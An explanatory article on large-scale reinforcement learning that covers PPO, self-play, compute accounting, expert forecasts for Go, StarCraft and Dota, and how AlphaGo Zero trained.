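# Reinforcement learning with massive compute, and the lesson that existing algorithms scale

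## Reinforcement learning, self-play and how compute is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI applied it with far more computing power than anyone had before. Their programs beat professional players at the board game Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and an OpenAI robot hand learned to turn a cube. Some of the systems' builders concluded that the algorithms had been good enough for a while and had just needed to be run at a larger scale.

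OpenAI (2018) made this claim in June, when its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, had just begun to beat amateur teams. A game of Dota lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the program, most of which have little effect on their own. RL researchers, including OpenAI's, had generally believed that tasks this long would need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical RL, in which one part of the system picks a sub-task lasting many steps and another part carries it out. OpenAI instead ran a much larger version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method from the year before, and concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise credited "existing" techniques for the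 program's later win over the world champions.

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also called the absence of hierarchical RL surprising, but attributed the Dota and StarCraft results partly to "novel actor-critic algorithms", alongside self-play and large-scale training infrastructure. Whether these results show that existing algorithms scale therefore depends on what "existing" means. A workable test is whether the learning rule was published before the project that scaled it up. PPO passes this test for OpenAI Five because it was published before the main training run began in June 2018, although OpenAI developed both.

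### States, rewards and discounting

In a game of noughts and crosses, the learning program (the agent) might play crosses. The state is the current board, and an action is a choice of empty square. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The policy is the function that maps a state to probabilities over actions. On an empty board it might give the centre 40%, each corner 10% and each side square 5%. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters.

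The agent's goal is a high return, which Samsami and Alimadad (2020), in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a win on this move counts 1, a win on the next move 0.9, and a win on the one after that 0.81. The value function gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. If the policy wins 60% of games from some position, loses 20% and draws the rest, that position has a value of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, ignoring the discount.

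Discounting hardly matters on a nine-square board. In Dota it sets how far ahead the agent can plan at all. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 over one training run. Since the agent acts about every 0.13 seconds, a future reward lost half its weight after 46 seconds under the first setting and after five minutes under the second. The longest such half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. (Berner and colleagues use a related measure, the horizon, which is the time per step divided by 1 − γ and comes out about 1.4 times as long as the half-life.)

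With a long horizon, the return that follows an action includes thousands of later events, nearly all unrelated to that action, so the evidence about any single decision is very noisy. This credit assignment problem was a good reason to expect long horizons to cause trouble.

### Policy gradients and the critic

A policy gradient method plays a batch of games with the current policy and records every state, action and reward. For each recorded move, it uses calculus to find which direction to shift the network's parameters to make that move more probable in that state. It scales each shift by the rewards that followed, averages the shifts over all the moves, updates the parameters by one small step and then plays new games. Moves followed by high rewards become more probable, and the alternatives less so, because probabilities must sum to one.

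In this raw form the method learns slowly. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimization in its Spinning Up course, derives two improvements. The first is to credit a move only with rewards that came after it. The second is to subtract a baseline, usually the value of the state. If the policy already wins 90% of games from some position, nearly every move there precedes a win, so raw returns would make even poor moves more likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves only the difference between the actual result and the expected one. In the position worth 0.4, a move that leads to a win scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and a move that leads to a loss scores −1 − 0.4 = −1.4.

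The difference between what an action yields and what the policy would get on average from that state is the action's advantage, written A. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, since it amounts to pushing every action up or down together, and the probabilities cannot all rise. It does cut the noise, so the method needs fewer games. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the resulting estimator, which for a batch of N recorded moves comes to

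$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where π is the policy, θ its parameters, and s, a and A with the index i are the state, the action and the estimated advantage of the i-th move.

Nobody knows the true value function of a complicated game, so an actor-critic method learns it along with the policy, which is called the actor. The critic is a second network, or a second output of the same one, that learns to predict returns by minimizing its squared error. Besides supplying the baseline, the critic lets learning start before a game is over. The method adds the rewards from a short stretch of play to the critic's estimate for the rest of the game, then compares the total with the critic's estimate at the start of the stretch. OpenAI Five's machines sent data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, while a whole game could take up to two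 hours to run. Errors in the critic's predictions carry over into the advantage estimates.

### PPO's clipped objective

A policy gradient is only valid for the policy that played the games. After one update the policy has changed, and strictly speaking the old games are out of date. Throwing them away after a single step is wasteful, but Schulman and colleagues report that taking many steps on the same data often leads to destructively large updates. PPO is a compromise that allows several passes over a batch and removes the incentive to move far. It tracks the probability ratio r, which is the probability the new policy gives an action divided by the probability the old policy gave it. For each recorded move it computes the term below, and it maximizes the average of these terms over the batch:

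$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r)\,A\big), \qquad \text{clip}(r) = \min\big(\max(r,\ 1-\epsilon),\ 1+\epsilon\big)$$

With a clipping range ε of 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

Suppose an action has become one and a half times as likely as it was, so r = 1.5. If the action was good, with an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective takes the minimum, 1.2, which would not rise if the action became even more likely, so the gradient for that sample is zero. If the action was bad, with an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the full penalty remains and the gradient makes the action less likely. The reverse holds for an action that has become half as likely: if it was bad, the term stops at −0.8 and the gradient is zero, but if it was good, the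 term is unclipped and the gradient makes the action more likely.

Even with clipping, the new policy can end up too far from the old one, according to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, another chapter of the same course. Its code stops updating the policy when the two differ too much. Liu (2026) points out that other factors also keep the ratios near 1, such as optimization starting there.

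When they introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of its objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Without any clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random play. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.74 for the best version that penalized large policy changes instead. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 when they scored average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. When they scored only the last hundred episodes, another algorithm, ACER, won 28 and PPO won 19. The policy networks in the comparison of objectives had two hidden layers of 64 units, while OpenAI Five would later have about 159 million parameters. PPO looked simple and dependable, but these results gave no indication that it could learn 45-minute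 team games. PPO has lasted, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes the clipped objective as its starting point.

### Self-play and the supply of data

In self-play, the agent trains on games against itself or its own earlier versions. This needs no human games, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the games stay informative as both improve. OpenAI calls this a natural curriculum and reports that the characters wandered aimlessly in the first Dota games but were using basic human strategies after several days of training.

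An agent that plays only against its latest self could cycle through the same strategies, forgetting what it learned earlier. For example, it could learn to play rock, then paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. To avoid this, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against past versions.

On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn from games that the current policy has just played. Off-policy methods can learn from experience that a different, usually older, policy gathered, and typically keep it in a large store called a replay buffer. They get more out of each game. When thousands of machines play while others update the network, the games always lag a little behind the policy, so the boundary between the two kinds of method blurs in practice. Some distributed systems correct for this lag explicitly. Fresh data mattered a lot for PPO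 at scale. In small experiments on the early part of Dota training, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent at all.

An algorithm like this goes through games very quickly, so it needs a fast simulator. An RL agent makes its own data by acting, so twice as many machines can play twice as many games, whereas a program that learns from a fixed set of labelled photographs eventually runs out. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years' worth of Dota every day on 128,000 processor cores, even though Dota is slow to simulate. Its logic takes milliseconds per tick, while a Go or chess engine takes nanoseconds. A physical robot gets only one day of experience per day. Berner and colleagues therefore limited their generalization to two-team, zero-sum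 environments that hundreds of thousands of copies can simulate in parallel, which excludes most human jobs.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Researchers track progress in these games with rating systems. Elo, which comes from chess, turns the difference d between two players' ratings into an expected score for the stronger one:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 200-point Elo gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, or roughly a 75% chance of winning if draws are rare. A 400-point gap gives 0.91. TrueSkill is similar, but it estimates both each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it can rate teams. Berner and colleagues set a random Dota agent at 0, and on their TrueSkill scale a gap of about 8.3 points meant an 80% chance of winning. The same odds correspond to about 240 Elo points, so ratings from the two systems can't be compared directly.

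Both systems measure strength only relative to a pool of opponents, and both assume that a single number can describe it, an assumption that fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The curves can also overstate early progress. OpenAI Five's TrueSkill rose quickly to 200, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this was partly because learning to beat bad agents consistently is easy.

### Petaflop/s-days and the meanings of scale

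The usual unit of training compute in this literature is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit measures a total amount of work, so a thousand chips running for a day count the same as a hundred running for ten days.

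OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes two ways to estimate the compute used in training. The first multiplies the number of additions and multiplications in the network by the number of training examples and passes. The second multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the days of training and an assumed utilization, usually a third. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, the two methods give 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three. It estimates 0.000027 petaflop/s-days for DQN, an early Atari-playing agent. Berner and colleagues estimate 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five, tens of millions of times more than DQN. OpenAI's definition covers only neural-network operations, so it excludes the computation needed to run the game.

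A single total hides what the compute went on. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues approximate training compute as

$$C \approx 6NBS$$

where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size and S the number of updates. Doubling any one of the three doubles the bill, and they do different things. A larger network can represent a more complicated policy. Longer training gives the policy more updates. A larger batch averages over more experience before each update, which makes the gradient less noisy and lets more machines work at once, but with diminishing returns: in early Dota training, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times as large reached the same rating only about 2.5 times sooner. Compared with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, they used batches 50 to 150 times as large, a network 20 times as large and a training time 25 times as long.

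The number of games played is separate from the amount of compute used. After its program beat the world champions, OpenAI put the program's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota and its compute at a rounded 800 petaflop/s-days. Training a larger network on the same number of games would have taken more compute, so someone who says that "more scale" beat Dota might mean more games or more compute.

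Programs can also use compute to search during play. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play before each move, concentrating on the promising ones. More time per move can therefore improve its play without further training. Figures for training compute don't include this search during play. OpenAI Five did no search and sampled each action directly from its network's output.

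## What experts expected of Go, StarCraft and Dota before 2018

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to nil in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result early the next year. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016). People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had not expected such a win for another decade or more. Some experts had predicted that long a wait, but others had come within a year of the right date, and hardly any had stated how much computing power they were assuming.

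### Forecasts for Go

In 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the New York Times suggested that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer" (quoted in *Notch one more for computers*). Go programs were very weak at the time. Late that year, the leading program, Handtalk, lost one of three games to trainee professionals despite starting with eleven extra stones on the board, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

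Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, is the usual source for the claim that Go was a decade away. *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014), in the American Go E-Journal, summarizes the *Wired* article for which Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz recalled that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had said much the same in 2007.

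In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage points to two forecasters who expected the milestone sooner. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that Go would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and projected superhuman play in four years. In the table, the outcome is the win over Lee Sedol.

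| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied date | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1997 | 100 years or more | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Hsu | 2007 | About 10 years | 2017 | 1 year too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 4 years | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | 5 years at most | By 2020 | Correct |

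Five forecasts are too few to show what experts in general believed, and Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on computer Go. The one forecast based on a trend did well, but partly by luck, because the trend did not continue smoothly.

The program Zen rose from 1-dan on the KGS Go server in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. The conversion on computer-go.info puts a top professional at about 9-dan on the amateur scale, four ranks above Zen's 2012 level. At Zen's pace, a program would have reached 9-dan in 2015, but progress slowed, and an experimental version of Zen only briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016. At that slower pace, the last two ranks would have taken until about 2019 or 2020. This estimate is rough because rating systems differ a lot between servers and countries, but it puts AlphaGo a few years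 ahead of the trend rather than a decade. Brundage also thought a few years was possible.

The trend was partly due to better hardware, which helped only some algorithms. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs, although chess programs could use them to look further ahead. In 2006 a search method called UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, made extra processors useful again because programmers could easily split the search between them. In late 2014 programmers began to add deep neural networks. So when Coulom made his estimate, a much larger computer would already have helped a Go program, but networks like AlphaGo's were only just coming into use.

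### AlphaGo's strength once its hardware is counted

Brundage argued that AlphaGo was a smaller advance than it appeared. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. Crazy Stone, for example, used no GPUs. According to computer-go.info, the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while the programs at a computer Go event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops.

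DeepMind had published Elo ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, ranging from around 2,200 for the smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, to well over 3,000 for the largest. By the Elo formula, an 800-point gap gives the stronger side an expected score of 99%. Brundage judged the smallest version to be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He thought that comparing Crazy Stone with the largest AlphaGo confused the best play possible on a small computer with the best play possible on a huge one. He also wanted to adjust for data and effort, because AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games and 15 to 20 people had worked on it, many more than on any previous Go program he knew of.

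The ratings don't show how much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. They compare its play with different amounts of search hardware, at two seconds a move, so they don't measure the effect of the compute used in training. DeepMind's paper also reported that the neural networks matched the best search programs without searching, which extra search hardware can't explain. Nobody had run AlphaGo and its rivals on equal machines, though Brundage conceded that AlphaGo was probably somewhat better for the same hardware, by an unknown amount.

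Brundage also used compute to predict AlphaGo's rating. He extended the line relating GPUs to Elo to the equivalent of roughly five minutes of thinking per move, and got a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's. This assumed that extra hardware would keep improving play at the same rate. He wrote that a win should raise confidence that deep RL scales, and that a loss might mean some aspects of cognition respond less well to this approach. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had been improving the program since October, as Brundage expected, so the match did not isolate the effect of hardware.

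### The 2016 survey and its two game questions

The largest set of forecasts comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, so 42 answered the Go question and 24 the StarCraft one.

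AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by then, but the Go question concerned a harder task. Respondents estimated when a machine would "Defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The question included estimates of about a hundred million self-play games for AlphaGo and about 50,000 lifetime games for Lee Sedol, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. The median estimate was 17.6 years, or about 2034. This was a forecast about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a program needs, so AlphaGo's victories do not contradict it.

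The StarCraft question set no limit on practice. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), it asked when a machine working from video of the screen would win at least half its games against the top human players. The median answer was six years, or 2022. For both games, respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

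Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were:

| Task | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% | Chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Go, with a human number of games | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | 10% / 25% / 60% |
| StarCraft II, from video | 2 / 5 / 10 | 70% / 90% / 99% |

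The answers in the two Go rows differ widely. One group gave a 50% chance of success within 8.5 years, while the other gave a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues arrived at 17.6 years by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves across both groups. The choice of statistics also affects the StarCraft estimate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives two estimates of the 50% date from the 2016 answers, 2022.5 and 2023.3.

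Whether the StarCraft milestone came early depends on how strictly one reads the survey question. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals by 2019, about three years ahead of the median forecast, but it got its information from the game's software rather than from video. *Atari early* calls the milestone close but not exactly settled. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, from February 2023, counts it as not met, after its author changed his mind, which would mean the forecasters were too optimistic.

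### Dota and the case for hierarchy

The 2016 survey had no Dota question. The clearest dated expectations come from OpenAI in June 2018. Its researchers had expected OpenAI Five to "lose soundly" to an amateur team and a semi-professional team, but it won two of its first three games against each. They aimed to beat top professionals that August with a limited set of heroes, and warned that they might not succeed. OpenAI Five lost to professional teams that month and beat the world champions the following April.

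OpenAI's researchers were surprised mostly by the method, because they had expected to need something like hierarchical RL. In a two-level version, an upper policy might choose to capture a particular tower and leave the individual moves to a lower policy until that sub-task ends. The lower policy can learn from whether it completed the sub-task, and the upper policy from the game's rewards.

Splitting a game into sub-tasks promised to shorten the problem. If each sub-task lasts 200 moves, a 20,000-move game becomes 100 upper-level decisions, fewer than the roughly 150 moves that OpenAI gives for a game of Go. Discounting also becomes much less severe. With OpenAI Five's initial discount factor of 0.998, a win 20,000 moves away counts for about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its full value, and with 0.9997 it still counts for only 0.25%. An upper-level policy with a discount factor of 0.99 would give a win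 100 decisions away 37% of its value.

A hierarchy should also help with exploration. An agent that picks a random direction at every step typically ends up about 20 steps from its starting point after 400 steps. If it keeps to each random direction for 100 steps, it typically ends up about 200 steps away. That is a big advantage in a game where heroes must cross a large map to find anything worth doing.

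OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* reports that during training, the learning signal passed back through only 16 time steps of the network's memory, or 2.1 seconds of play. Later rewards could influence the policy only through the critic's estimates of future reward. But OpenAI's engineers hand-coded some of what a hierarchy was meant to provide. They rewarded intermediate achievements such as kills and gold, and during training they assigned heroes to random parts of the map and penalized them for leaving too soon. The result is good evidence that Dota did not need a learned hierarchy, but weaker evidence that a long horizon is no obstacle by itself.

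OpenAI described the earlier belief only after its program had started winning, so the post can't establish how widely or how firmly researchers held it. The 2016 survey predates those wins and gives a hint. Its question about mastering every Atari game described games that "require planning to achieve sub-goals" as hard for existing methods. The median forecast for that milestone was 8.8 years, longer than for StarCraft, even though the StarCraft question listed long-term strategy among the game's difficulties. The survey didn't ask whether respondents thought existing methods could handle StarCraft or expected new ones to arrive in time.

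### What the forecasts assumed about compute

A forecast that gives only a date is hard to use as evidence about algorithms. If a program wins early, its method may have been better than the forecaster expected, or someone may have spent far more on computers. Game-AI specialists had seen the second possibility. Alex Champandard recalled that, at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's win, they generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress in Go. But apart from Brundage's extrapolation, none of these forecasts tied a level of play to an amount of hardware.

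AI Impacts reported what machine-learning researchers thought in 2016 about hardware's role in AI progress generally. Computing costs had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous decade, and 64 respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been if costs had fallen by a factor of only 5. Another question asked 59 respondents how much less there would have been with half as much progress in algorithms. The median answer to both was 50% less. So two years before OpenAI published its Dota results, researchers already gave hardware about as much credit as algorithms for past progress.

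## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017

On 18 October 2017, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely from self-play and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo. It used more training compute than any earlier AI system with a published estimate. It also used a new learning algorithm and a better network. Because DeepMind measured some of the network's effects separately, AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than the Lee Sedol match of how much scale contributed.

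### AlphaGo's design in 2015 and 2016

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built the original AlphaGo from several networks. First, a 13-layer policy network learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions played on the KGS server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier work. A copy of this network then improved through self-play with a policy gradient method until it won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

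A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share an outcome. The team therefore had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and kept one position from each.

During play, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested moves to explore. The program evaluated the positions it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast, weak policy played the game to the end. The rollout policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, while the full policy network took 3 milliseconds. The version that used both evaluations won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

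The original AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy trained only to imitate humans than with the stronger policy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best move. RL's main contribution to the finished program was therefore the value network.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

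Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games and the rollouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. The input is the stones on the board now and at the seven previous steps, plus the colour to move. For a position s, the network with parameters θ gives two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** is a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move.

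Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. For every move a that it considers in a position s, it stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that those visits reached. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

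Q is higher for moves that have led to good positions. U is higher for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this exploration.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three candidate moves. The square root is then 10, and with c = 1 the numbers might be:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
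| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.280 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.10 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.305 |

The next simulation tries C, although the network gave it the lowest probability and A has the better average. From there the program keeps applying the same rule until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the result in the average of every move along the way. If the new position is worth −0.14 to the player who chose C, C's average falls to 0.14 and its total to about 0.25. A now has the highest total, so the next simulation tries A.

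When the search ends, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities π:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With the temperature τ at 1, the search probabilities are each move's share of the visits. If the search later finds a problem with A, the 1,600 visits might be split 400, 1,000 and 200. The search probabilities are then 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, compared with the network's 60%, 30% and 10%. In self-play the program samples its first 30 moves from these probabilities, for variety, and then plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position so that the search can try any move.

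The program records each position with its search probabilities π and the game's final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to minimize

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalizes differences between the network's probabilities **p** and the search's probabilities π. In the example it is 1.17, and it would reach its minimum of 0.90 if **p** matched π exactly. The last term, which uses a different, very small constant c, keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting.

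Self-play and training ran at the same time. The best network so far played 25,000 games per round, while training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

### Why search improves the policy

The network in effect learns to predict the result of a search without running it. The next search starts from these better predictions, so it finds better moves with the same number of simulations, and the network then trains on those moves.

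A search usually beats the network's first guess because it checks that guess against many later positions. If a move looks good but has a strong reply, its average value drops once the simulations find the reply. Search can help even at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network's values are meaningless, because near the end of a game some simulations reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules. Accurate values can therefore appear first in the endgame and spread to earlier positions as training continues. Silver and colleagues describe the whole loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic technique that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using that estimate to improve it.

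This also eases the credit assignment problem. AlphaGo Zero trains its move probabilities to match the search probabilities π, which compare the alternative moves in each position, whereas a policy gradient method adjusts them directly to the game's result. In AlphaGo Zero, the result influences π only through the value estimates that guide the search.

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same idea, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A tree search is the expert, and a neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved network then guides the search. They published a first version, without value networks, after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper came out.

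Anthony and colleagues tested their method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, using a small 9×9 board. In an early experiment, a search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it. The network made the search half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its win rate to only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier tournament champion, with 10,000 search iterations each. When MoHex had ten times as many, the program still won 59.3%. A newer MoHex was about 250 Elo stronger on a larger board but was not available for testing, so they did not claim to have beaten the state of the art.

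Researchers who trained with the same algorithm estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation in training than they had. The algorithm therefore didn't need DeepMind's resources to work, at least on a small board. DeepMind had not published AlphaGo Zero's learning rule before scaling it up, so the rule counts as new, although its main parts, Monte Carlo tree search and policy iteration, already existed.

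### The two training runs

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. Its network had 20 residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of Lee's match in Seoul, with two hours per player. Learning was smooth, without the cycling and forgetting that the team expected from earlier research on self-play.

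The second run lasted 40 days, with 29 million games and 40 residual blocks. Silver and colleagues then rated the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60 games to 0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11 in a separate match with two hours per player. That win rate of 89% is close to the 87% that the Elo formula predicts from their ratings.

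Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played the move it rated most probable. By the Elo formula, it would still score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs, so training had made the network itself a strong player. Search added another 2,130 Elo points, which means that even after 40 days of training the network had learned only part of what a search could find.

### Human games and network design

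To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in the KGS games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. The self-play network's stronger play was also less like human play. After three days of training, it predicted 49.0% of professionals' moves correctly, against 54.3% for the human-trained network. It was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

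The experiment shows that imitating humans is worse than self-play, but not that self-play is worse when it starts from human games. AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that, because it used the same learning algorithm and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and handcrafted inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

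AlphaGo Lee had used separate policy and value networks, each with 12 plain convolutional layers. To measure how much the new design helped, the team trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games, one for each combination of plain or residual layers and separate or merged networks. They then tested each one in AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. By the Elo formula, a 600-point lead means an expected score of 97%.

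These gains came from design rather than more compute. All four networks learned from the same games and had the same time per move. The residual network was deeper and needed more computation per evaluation, which was a handicap in play because it left time for fewer simulations. The merged network was better partly because it needed less computation, but Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that learning both tasks at once had produced a more general representation of the board.

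The two gains add up to about 1,200 points, while 1,446 points separate AlphaGo Lee from the final AlphaGo Zero. The ratings come from different experiments, so the remaining 250 or so points don't measure what compute contributed. The four networks also learned from games that an already trained AlphaGo Zero had played, and producing those games took a lot of compute.

### Estimates of training compute

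AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. People often quote the four TPUs as its hardware, but it did not train on that machine. The paper also lists 64 GPUs for training, which only updated the network. Neither figure includes the machines that played the millions of self-play games.

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates how many of those machines the three-day run needed. At about 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games take some 414 million seconds. Finishing them in three days would require 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs at four per machine. At Google's public price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, the run would cost about $3 million. *Zero performance*, a thread on the computer-go mailing list, gives a lower estimate of more than 1,500 TPUs, which is still far more than the 64 GPUs.

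The 40-day run was much bigger. AlphaGo Zero is at the top of OpenAI's chart of training compute, with 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, and *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts the run at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This is more than twice the estimate for OpenAI Five, which trained later and on a game that looks much harder.

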